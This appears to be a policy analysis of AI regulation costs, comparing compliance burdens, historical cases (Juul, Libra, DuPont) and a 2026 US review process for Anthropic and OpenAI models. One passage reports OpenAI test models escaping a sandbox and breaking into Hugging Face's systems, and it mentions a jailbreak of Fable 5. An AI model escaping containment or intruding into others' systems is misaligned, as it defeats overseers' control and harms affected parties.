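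Official estimates of compliance costs for AI developers are scarce. One comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter under an executive order from President Biden that has since been rescinded. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, the bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. That is about $34,000 a year per company at $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's official analysts assumed for lawyers in a study of privacy rules.

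Three industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. They had an interest in a high figure, but official estimates of this kind are unreliable. A 2018 review by Congress's auditors found that one agency had underestimated the burden of its paperwork by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated it by more than 12 million hours. Even if the bureau's estimate were a hundred times too low, the cost would be only $3.4 million per company.

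In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost about €330,000 for a quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation, but this was for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built on top of a general-purpose model. The most detailed figures for general-purpose models themselves come from The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of meeting the European Parliament's proposal, which was tougher than the other versions then under negotiation. The table gives the paper's results by the amount of computing used to train a model. The totals in euros are sums of the paper's separate estimates.

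| Computing operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

From the first row to the last, the investment grows 33-fold but the compliance cost less than doubles, as expected when most of the cost is fixed. The Future Society assumed a developer would need five extra full-time staff for three to five months to test each model, plus an outside evaluation and documentation.

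The Future Society made some cautious assumptions, such as paying San Francisco salaries. But its estimate covers only the cost of testing and documenting a model, not the cost of fixing problems the tests find or releasing the model late. It was also made before there were technical standards to comply with. The estimate is probably better evidence that testing and documentation are cheap for a frontier developer than that complying with the whole law is cheap.

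Under the final EU rules, the code of practice has basic requirements for every provider of a general-purpose model, and safety and security requirements only for models with "systemic risk" (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025). The duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which started a year later, include recalling a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A recall could cost a developer far more than any of the figures in the table.

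There don't seem to be any public estimates of what a single developer pays to comply with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The best guide is what the laws require:

- SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists duties for every frontier developer, including publishing a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Large developers have further obligations.
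- The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- SB 315 will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

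California legislators considered more expensive requirements. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits several features of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but the final law doesn't require them.

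The Illinois audits are probably the most expensive of the state requirements. The Future Society estimated that one outside evaluation of the largest kind of model costs about €410,000. An audit of a company's whole safety program might cost several times as much, which would still be a small expense for a frontier developer.

### How size thresholds shift the burden

California and New York use the same two tests of size, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also have combined annual revenue above $500 million. New York exempts universities' academic research.

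If complying with all these laws cost a developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 0.03 percent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in sales and 4 percent, more than a hundred times the share, for one with $500 million. A $500 million revenue threshold exempts the smaller company from the duties that apply only to large developers. But a developer that grew from $499 million to $501 million would then take on up to $20 million in costs for $2 million in extra revenue, so it might delay crossing the threshold.

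The GDPR was hardest on small firms. The threshold nearly reverses that pattern by exempting the developers that a fixed cost might have driven out or kept from entering. The heaviest duties fall on the trigger firm and its closest rivals, companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of them would leave the market over $20 million a year, so each earns that much less. Laws with such a threshold make the trigger firm slightly worse off compared with exempt developers and have almost no effect on its position against its main rivals.

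Which firms count as small also depends on the test. A startup that has raised billions but sells little falls below the revenue threshold, while an AI lab owned by Google can't count as small. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which calls SB 53 the TFAIA, notes that an earlier version of the RAISE Act used computing instead of revenue and could have covered different companies.

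The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that the computing test could catch harmless systems and overlook smaller models that pose real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. A rival that reached the frontier with less computing might escape the rules that bind the trigger firm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to update them. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

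Bommasani and colleagues also argue that similar rules in different states reduce the burden on developers. One compliance team can serve California and New York more cheaply if both states cover the same companies and ask for similar documents. The federal process instead applies to models based on their capabilities, regardless of the developer's revenue.

### Money or delay

The federal review mainly delays a model's release, while the state laws mainly cost money. For example, a developer can publish its SB 53 transparency report on the day it releases a model.

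To compare compliance costs with delay, suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10 percent. For the company with $65 billion in sales, that is about $18 million a day, so the $20 million compliance cost equals a little more than one day of delay. A 30-day delay would cost the company about $530 million in revenue. For the company with $500 million in sales, the increase is about $137,000 a day, so $20 million equals 146 days of delay. The compliance cost exceeds the revenue lost to a 30-day delay only for companies with less than about $2.4 billion in revenue.

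These figures overstate the cost of delay, because serving customers uses expensive computing and some customers would buy later. But even if half of the larger company's $530 million would have been spent on computing, and four-fifths of the rest were only postponed, the delay would still cost the company about $53 million.

Delay also uses up a firm's lead, and AI leads can be short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and concludes that a country gains little lasting advantage by giving up safety rules for speed. A few months can still matter to a firm, however.

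Safety filters are the main exception to the rule that money matters less than delay. If a filter blocked enough harmless requests to lose the larger company 1 percent of its sales, it would cost $650 million a year, more than the 30-day delay. That cost would continue for as long as the product is on sale. But rivals with comparable models may need similar filters, in which case they would gain little advantage.

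Delay is therefore probably a larger burden for a frontier developer than the fixed costs of compliance. Those costs could matter a good deal to a company just above the $500 million threshold, but they are too small to decide whether Anthropic gains on OpenAI or Google. That depends much more on how long each company waits for approval and how many customers its filters drive away.

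## Firms that provoked regulation in other industries

Few firms in the drug, device and privacy studies had provoked regulation of their whole industry, so firms that did so have to be studied one at a time. Three well-known examples are Juul, the e-cigarette company; Facebook, which planned a currency called Libra; and DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Juul lost most of its value, Facebook never launched Libra, and DuPont kept its business and may have gained.

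### Juul and e-cigarettes

Pax Labs launched the Juul, a slim device that vaporizes nicotine liquid from a replaceable pod, in June 2015. Juul's share of e-cigarette sales in conventional stores rose from 9 percent in June 2017 to 77 percent in December 2018, according to *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* The cigarette company Altria then paid $12.8 billion for a minority stake in Juul's maker, according to Kary and LaVito's *Altria drastically distances itself from Juul after writedown* (2020). Juul was popular with teenagers, who liked flavors such as mango and mint.

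Juul hastened enforcement of an existing rule. The FDA had gained authority over e-cigarettes in 2016 but gave companies until 2022 to apply for permission to keep selling them. Health groups sued, and in May 2019 a federal court ruled that the FDA had exceeded its authority and that its delay had contributed to the surge in teenage vaping, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019). The groups singled out Juul in their statement on the ruling, Courthouse News reported. The judge ordered every manufacturer to apply within ten months, according to the American Lung Association's *In Public Health Win, Federal Court Sets 10-Month Deadline for E-Cigarette Makers* (2019). The deadline later moved to September 9, 2020.

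The table shows how long four products waited for an FDA decision. The decision dates come from the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*. The filing dates come from the agency's review of each product, except Vuse Alto's, which comes from Reynolds American's *Reynolds Completes 2020 PMTA Submissions with Vuse Alto E-Cigarette Applications* (2020).

| Product | Maker | Applied | Authorized | Months |
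|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuse Solo | Reynolds | October 2019 | October 2021 | 24 |
| NJOY Ace | NJOY | March 2020 | April 2022 | 25 |
| Vuse Alto | Reynolds | September 2020 | July 2024 | 46 |
| Juul | Juul Labs | July 2020 | July 2025 | 60 |

Vuse Alto is the best comparison because it was Juul's main competitor and its maker, Reynolds, applied only five weeks after Juul did. Juul won authorization a year after Alto.

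On June 23, 2022, the FDA denied Juul's application and ordered its products off the market, citing insufficient evidence about their toxicity, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2022). An appeals court suspended the order the next day. The FDA put its own hold on the order in July and withdrew the order in June 2024, according to National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025). The FDA attributed the withdrawal to new court decisions and information from Juul. When it later authorized Juul's tobacco and menthol pods, the FDA cited a two-year study in which many smokers had switched completely from cigarettes.

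Juul complained in 2022 that the FDA was holding it to a different standard from its rivals, RTTNews reported. The FDA's withdrawal of its denial gives the complaint some support. But the FDA also refused rivals' products, including Vuse Alto's menthol pods in 2023, and by July 2024 it had authorized only 34 e-cigarette products, after receiving applications for nearly 27 million tobacco products of various kinds (FDA, 2024).

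#### How Juul lost its lead

The slow review doesn't explain why Juul fell to second place. In 2019 Juul discontinued the flavors that had brought in most of its sales, according to Perrone's *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (2026). By early April 2022, more than two months before the FDA denied Juul's application, Vuse had passed Juul with 35 percent of the market, Tobacco Reporter's *Smoore Flattered by FDA Marketing Orders* (2022) noted.

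Earlier FDA approval also doesn't explain why Vuse overtook Juul. Truth Initiative's *Key concerns about FDA’s first e-cigarette authorization for Vuse Solo* pointed out that Solo had no significant market share, while Alto accounted for nearly 95 percent of Vuse sales. Alto was not authorized until 2024, so Vuse overtook Juul with a product that, like Juul's, was still waiting for FDA authorization.

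Altria's accounts also suggest that most of the damage came early. Kary and LaVito reported that Altria valued its $12.8 billion stake at $4.2 billion at the end of 2019, before Juul had applied. *Altria invested $13 billion in Juul* (Perrone, 2022) reported that Altria cut the value from $1.6 billion to $450 million after the denial, a drop equal to about 9 percent of what it originally paid. Juul also agreed to pay roughly $3 billion to settle lawsuits over teenage use, which arose from its past conduct and not from the review.

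Early authorization seemed to be worth something to a buyer. In March 2023 Altria agreed to pay $2.75 billion for NJOY, plus up to $500 million if regulators approved more of NJOY's products, Fortune (2023) reported. NJOY had about 3 percent of the market. Days earlier, Altria had given up its whole Juul stake, which Altria (2023) valued at $250 million, in exchange for a patent license. The gap between the two figures overstates what authorization was worth, because Altria held only a minority stake in Juul and the lawsuits had depressed its value.

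NJOY's advantage didn't last. In January 2025, when Juul had not yet won authorization for its own product, a US trade agency found that the NJOY Ace infringed four of Juul's patents and barred imports of the device, according to Bloomberg Law's *Juul Wins Imports Ban on Altria Vaping Devices at Trade Agency* (2025).

#### Sellers who ignored the FDA

Much of the market went to companies that never obtained permission. In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would concentrate enforcement on flavored cartridges like Juul's. Customers switched to flavored disposable e-cigarettes. *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands* (Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that disposables grew from 24.7 percent of units sold in January 2020 to 51.8 percent in December 2022.

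*Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) estimates from store scanner data that unauthorized products made up 69.4 percent of e-cigarette sales by value by that month. The true share could be lower, because makers can relabel authorized products without telling the public, or higher, because the data leave out vape shops and websites. Either way, the result resembles the earlier three-firm example, in which a rule on two firms mostly helped a third that the regulator couldn't reach.

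Juul survived, and was the second-largest brand, behind Vuse, in a list of early 2026 sales from NAQC (2026). In August 2026 the FDA authorized Juul2, the first new version of Juul's main product that the company could sell in the United States in more than a decade.

### Facebook's Libra and stablecoins

On June 18, 2019, Facebook announced plans for Libra, a *stablecoin*, which is a digital token whose issuer holds reserves to keep its value steady. Facebook and 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, planned to back it with several national currencies and launch it in the first half of 2020. Facebook had more than two billion users, so central banks had to consider that a private currency might spread quickly around the world.

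The same day, Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called on Facebook to halt the project. Powell told Congress in July that it could not go forward until Facebook had dealt with serious concerns about privacy, money laundering and financial stability. In October a G7 working group concluded that no global stablecoin should begin operating until its developers had addressed such risks. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard had already quit the project by then.

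The remaining partners tried to satisfy the regulators. In April 2020 they proposed simpler coins, each tied to a single currency, and sought a Swiss payments license. They renamed the project Diem that December. In May 2021 they gave up on the Swiss license and moved to the United States, where a small California bank, Silvergate, was to issue the coin. Diem sold its assets to Silvergate for about $182 million in January 2022, 31 months after the announcement. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead. Silvergate never launched the coin and announced its liquidation in March 2023.

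David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, wrote in 2024 that the team had answered every legal objection and that the project was killed for political reasons. Levey said in 2022 that a senior regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen. Both men ran the project, so this is one side's account. But the repeated redesigns make it less likely that the original technical plan was the only obstacle.

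Meanwhile, other companies kept issuing stablecoins. When Facebook announced Libra, Tether had about $3.5 billion of its dollar coin in circulation, and Circle had well under $1 billion. When President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on stablecoins, on July 18, 2025, Tether had about $160 billion and Circle had more than $60 billion. Circle had gone public the month before.

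The GENIUS Act gives regulators 120 days to decide on a stablecoin issuer's complete application, which is approved automatically if they miss the deadline. The law also requires issuers to hold safe reserves, such as cash and short-term Treasury debt. Circle already held mostly such assets. Tether held some assets that the law doesn't allow, including bitcoin and gold, but the law gave existing issuers time to adapt. In September 2025, Tether announced a separate coin for American customers.

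Under the act, Facebook, now called Meta, would need the unanimous agreement of the Treasury secretary and the heads of two banking regulators to issue a stablecoin. This extra requirement applies to any public company that is not mainly a financial business, such as Amazon, but it addresses almost exactly what alarmed officials about Libra.

Libra's influence is clearer in the official reports of 2019 to 2021, and in the European Union's September 2020 proposal to regulate stablecoins, than in the GENIUS Act. By 2025 the market had grown enormously, TerraUSD, a large stablecoin, had collapsed, and the president supported the industry. Facebook probably lost less by triggering the GENIUS Act than by trying to launch Libra before any law existed, because it had no product on sale and could earn nothing from Libra while it waited.

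### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold under the name Freon for refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory but promised to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

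The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont worked on substitutes for a few years but largely stopped around 1980. The candidates cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a rule, and the threat of further rules had faded.

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits on CFCs and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production in half by the end of the century. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out, and on March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated Northern Hemisphere, and on March 24 DuPont announced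 that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments later moved the end of production in rich countries up to January 1996.

DuPont needed no approval to keep selling CFCs in the meantime. It planned to stop a year early, until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked it to continue so that owners of older cars could refill their air conditioners. Makers of substitutes came under a review program in the 1990s, but they generally had to give the EPA only 90 days' notice before a sale. DuPont and its British competitor ICI were soon selling HFC-134a, which doesn't damage the ozone layer, in place of the main CFC used in car air conditioners.

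#### Whether DuPont profited

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported a ban on CFCs because it expected a competitive advantage. DuPont had strong research laboratories and some progress on substitutes, and it could charge more for new specialty chemicals than for CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity. On this account, a ban would raise costs for DuPont's rivals, because smaller CFC makers could less easily afford the research.

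Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the science and the threat of regulation, and rejects the idea that DuPont changed its mind because of a secret breakthrough in substitutes. The timing supports Parson on the last step, since DuPont refused a phase-out on March 4 and accepted one 20 days later, and its research on substitutes can't have advanced much in between. DuPont also had a defensive reason to want an international agreement, because without one Congress or the EPA might have restricted American producers while European ones carried on.

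The two accounts are partly compatible, since new evidence can explain the timing of DuPont's move and the company's research strength how it could afford to make it. CFCs brought in about $600 million in 1987, only 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so DuPont could take a risk with them that a company like Juul couldn't take with its only product.

DuPont could also have profited from the limits on CFCs. The EPA gave existing makers free production rights in proportion to what they had made in 1986. Such a quota can legally restrict output, which competitors may not agree to do among themselves. In the earlier two-firm example, limiting each firm to 3 units raised its profit from 16 to 18. Congress took back much of the gain from the CFC quotas with a tax that started in 1990 at $1.37 a pound for the most common types, more than the chemicals had cost before the quotas.

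It is hard to say how much DuPont earned. It had to pay for new plants and close old ones, and ICI and others sold the same main substitute. The producers also shared the cost of testing the new chemicals for toxicity, which reduced any advantage from DuPont's larger budget. Many customers stopped buying this family of chemicals. Electronics factories, for example, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water. DuPont probably did better than smaller CFC makers, but it is unclear whether it did better than it would have without a ban.

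The case for a profit motive is stronger for the next round of rules. HFC-134a turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and DuPont and Honeywell developed and patented a replacement. Honeywell and Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, then backed the 2020 American law that phases down the older gases.

### What separated winners from losers

Four conditions might explain why these firms fared so differently.

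| | Juul | Facebook | DuPont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a product that met the new rule | Partly: tobacco and menthol pods, but not its best-selling flavors | Unclear, despite several redesigns | Not at first, but it had years to develop one |
| Could sell during the review or phase-out | Yes, but only its existing product | No | Yes, in shrinking amounts |
| Officials distrusted it in particular | Probably | Yes | Little sign of it |
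| Rivals already complied | A few small products did | Circle largely did | No |

Three cases can't show which condition mattered most. These three are also famous, and a firm that provoked a minor rule and then carried on as before would have attracted little attention. Other factors affected each firm's fortunes. Juul faced changing tastes among teenagers, Facebook had just been through a scandal over users' data, and DuPont had dozens of other businesses. None of the three is a clear case of one firm triggering regulation, since the e-cigarette rule predated Juul's success, the GENIUS Act came six years after Libra, and DuPont was one of many CFC makers.

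DuPont could support a ban because it expected to have a compliant substitute to sell. Facebook offered one design after another without success, so a product that seems to meet the rule isn't enough if officials can still refuse it. Anthropic is closer to DuPont in this respect, because it had a fix for Fable 5 within 18 days. But the fix, a new filter, keeps an existing product on sale rather than opening a new market, and it would give Anthropic an advantage only if rivals found such filters much harder to build.

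**Selling during the review.** Juul probably survived its five-year review only because the court and the FDA let it keep selling. Libra had no sales during its review, and Tether and Circle built up a customer base while it waited. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days but could keep selling its older models. Its next models may be in Libra's position, earning nothing until the government approves them, though reviews so far have taken weeks, not years. A wait as long as Juul's to sell an updated device would hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Juul, because vaping customers will buy a ten-year-old design, while an AI developer that can't release new models quickly falls behind.

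**Distrust of the firm** can make approval harder to get, and Facebook is the clearest example. Five weeks after it announced Libra, the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion for violating users' privacy, and officials who might have tolerated a stablecoin from a bank had little wish to let Facebook run one. Juul faced similar trouble even after the FDA authorized its menthol pods. In a 2025 letter, Senator Durbin's office asked the agency to justify that decision and hand over its correspondence with the company. Anthropic also has a serious problem with distrust, given the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label and the quarrel over who could use Mythos. Still, Commerce lifted its order in less than three weeks, while Facebook's partners negotiated for more than two years and never got permission.

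A firm that provokes regulation can lose out to rivals that already comply or that can sell without approval. DuPont's competitors also had to replace their CFCs, so none could simply take its customers. Circle and Tether had working products when the GENIUS Act arrived, but Facebook did not. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5, its customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same evening. No settled government test existed yet, so OpenAI could sell its model without passing one, much as Vuse Alto took Juul's customers years before the FDA authorized it.

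## How the 2026 review process treated Anthropic's rivals

OpenAI waited 13 days for the general launch of GPT-5.6, while Anthropic had to keep Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Those are the only two delays with public start and end dates. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division don't seem to have held back or withdrawn a model at the government's request. The process hardly affects developers who publish their models' weights.

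### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The model came in three versions, a flagship called Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Shortly before the launch, two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

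In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news" before announcing that the company would start with a limited preview of its new model. About 20 customers had approval to use the model at first, and OpenAI named none of them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of approval process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. It complied because it thought doing so was the surest way to a broad launch within weeks.

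CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials cleared the broad launch on July 7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. A White House official disputed that the launch had been cleared, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." This statement is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model.

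OpenAI also had to alter its product. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman said the company made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, but that he gave no details. The preview also held back all three versions, even though OpenAI said Terra performed only about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale at twice the price, so for customers with routine work the government's request mostly delayed a price cut.

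### Thirteen days against nineteen

The table shows when customers could use the two models.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | On general sale | Not released |
| June 12 to 26 | Off the market | Not released |
| June 26 to July 1 | Off the market | About 20 approved customers |
| July 1 to 9 | On general sale | Approved customers only |
| From July 9 | On general sale | On general sale |

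A withdrawal does a different kind of harm from a staged launch. OpenAI lost early sales of a product that hardly anyone depended on yet, and its existing customers kept using GPT-5.5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after people had started using it. Few of them could have built much on it in three days, so the immediate disruption was probably modest. But every customer learned that an Anthropic model could suddenly be withdrawn, which may have affected their decisions about its other products.

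The staged launch also gave OpenAI time to prepare, and the company said it would use the preview to learn where its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Anthropic, by contrast, had little notice of the June 2026 order, and no customers were using Fable 5 while it built a new filter.

Without any government action, Fable 5 would have been on sale for 17 days before GPT-5.6 arrived. The effective-lead formula adds OpenAI's delay to that figure and subtracts Anthropic's:

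17 + 13 − 19 = 11 days

Those 11 days are the three before the withdrawal and the eight between Fable 5's return and the general launch of GPT-5.6. Only the last eight came after officials had finished with Anthropic's model.

The earlier example gives a rough estimate of each company's losses. If a lone seller earns 36 a month and each of two sellers earns 16, Anthropic would have earned about 27 between June 9 and July 9 without government action. Instead it earned about 13, a loss of 14, while OpenAI lost about 7. Anthropic would have gained from the government's action only if OpenAI's delay had lasted more than 34 days. These profits are invented, and they ignore what both companies earned from older models in the meantime, but Anthropic loses more than OpenAI for a wide range of numbers.

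Anthropic kept a lead only because of the government's request to OpenAI. Without that request, GPT-5.6 would have gone on general sale five days before Fable 5 came back, leaving Anthropic even worse off.

Anthropic's delay was 46 percent longer than OpenAI's, a somewhat bigger gap than the 34 percent Stern found between pioneering medical devices and their followers, but one pair of models can't confirm that pattern. The delays also include only lost selling time, not any private review beforehand. OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic shut down Fable 5, and Anthropic says it told the government about Fable 5 several times before launching it.

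Some evidence suggests that the short lead mattered commercially. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans and charge for it by use because it was worried about computing capacity. In July it decided instead to keep the model in its more expensive plans from July 20, with limits. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison attributes the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and, perhaps to a lesser extent, from the Chinese model Kimi. He is inferring this from outside the company, but the timing fits, since the announcement came within ten days of Sol's general launch.

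### Why OpenAI got gentler treatment

Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI and the administration both regarded GPT-5.6 as on a par with Mythos 5. Yet OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic got an order that threatened prosecution.

Timing explains part of the difference. Officials could ask OpenAI to delay a model it hadn't released, but Fable 5 was already on sale when they became alarmed. OpenAI also knew by then what might happen to a company that argued. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. If so, OpenAI learned from that treatment without having to undergo it, though it had begun cooperating with officials before June 12.

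Hostility toward Anthropic is another possible explanation, and an incident in July offers a partial test of it. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This seems more serious than the Fable 5 jailbreak, because it was an actual break-in. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked the administration for an independent investigation, according to the group's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. There don't seem to be any reports that the Commerce Department restricted an OpenAI model in response.

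The two cases are only partly comparable. Stopping sales would have done little about models that OpenAI was still testing internally, and by late July officials had weeks of experience and were finishing a formal process. Still, if the government had reacted to danger alone, it would probably have treated the two companies more alike. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the June approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. In such a system, a company's standing with officials can easily affect how long it waits.

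### Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division

In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated the agreements they had signed in 2024. Meta was not part of the announcement.

Little else is public about how the government treated these companies. Google and Meta both announced updates to their leading models in the first week of September, and neither seems to have reported a government delay. Officials may have reviewed the updates quietly. Or they may have judged that the models weren't capable enough to need review, since the source who explained the request to OpenAI described it as "what's happening with models of that caliber".

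A company that escapes review because its models are slightly behind the frontier gains a little from the regime. It can sell its current model while the leaders wait, and customers who can't get the newest model may try it. That advantage probably won't last, because if officials keep using Mythos as the threshold for review, every serious developer will soon surpass it and need review too.

On the public evidence, Anthropic lost 19 days relative to Google, Meta and SpaceX, and 6 days relative to OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is well documented, but the 19-day figure assumes there were no unreported reviews.

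### Later releases

GPT-6 Astra went through the formal framework that the administration completed in August. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it." Neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have said how long the review took.

OpenAI had its own reason to delay Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety rules. A model at that level might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused Astra about a month before its release, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If the government tested Astra during that pause, its review may have delayed the release very little.

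OpenAI again launched in stages, giving Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and promising it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month, the company held back GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026). Neither delay should be blamed on the approval regime without evidence that officials asked for it.

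Anthropic has since made two successors to Fable 5 generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price 20 percent below Fable 5.1's and lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the cloud providers that offer the model. How long the government spent reviewing either model doesn't appear to be public.

| Model | Known government action | Delay to general sale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Export-control order after launch | 19 days |
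| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited preview | 13 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Review under the voluntary framework | Not public |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | None reported | Not public |

Anthropic's only measurable delay was longer than OpenAI's. It is impossible to say whether the gap later grew or shrank, though there are weak signs that it shrank. Anthropic doesn't seem to have withdrawn a model under government pressure since July, and it announced an update to its leading model in the same week that OpenAI launched Astra. Altman predicted in July that OpenAI's next review would be "much smoother" because the company now understood the process, and Anthropic had presumably learned at least as much by then.

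### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials then refused to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The framework is seven pages long. It lets companies submit *closed models*, whose weights they keep private, for government review under agreed security terms. The White House previewed it to a select group of technology companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers generally had no part in the administration's conversations. However, while officials were still planning the executive order, they briefed Reflection AI, a smaller developer, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo in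 *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to President Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that some portions may have to stay secret for national security. But they argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source labs, and could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the biggest developers' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same case.

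The argument is sound but limited. A developer that can't read the framework has to guess how to plan its tests and launch date. Stern found that published guidance sped up approvals of medical devices. Publication would probably help a small AI developer less than the FDA's guidance helped device makers, because seven pages can't hold much technical detail and the test that decides which models are covered is classified. Few small developers now have a model powerful enough to need a review, so the harm is mostly in the future.

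Secrecy doesn't favor Anthropic over OpenAI, because both deal regularly with the officials who run the process. It may even help large rivals at Anthropic's expense. Officials developed their approach partly by testing Anthropic's models and negotiating over them. Any big company that saw the preview learned that approach without having a product taken off the market. Small developers can't benefit from Anthropic's experience in the same way.

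#### The administration's response

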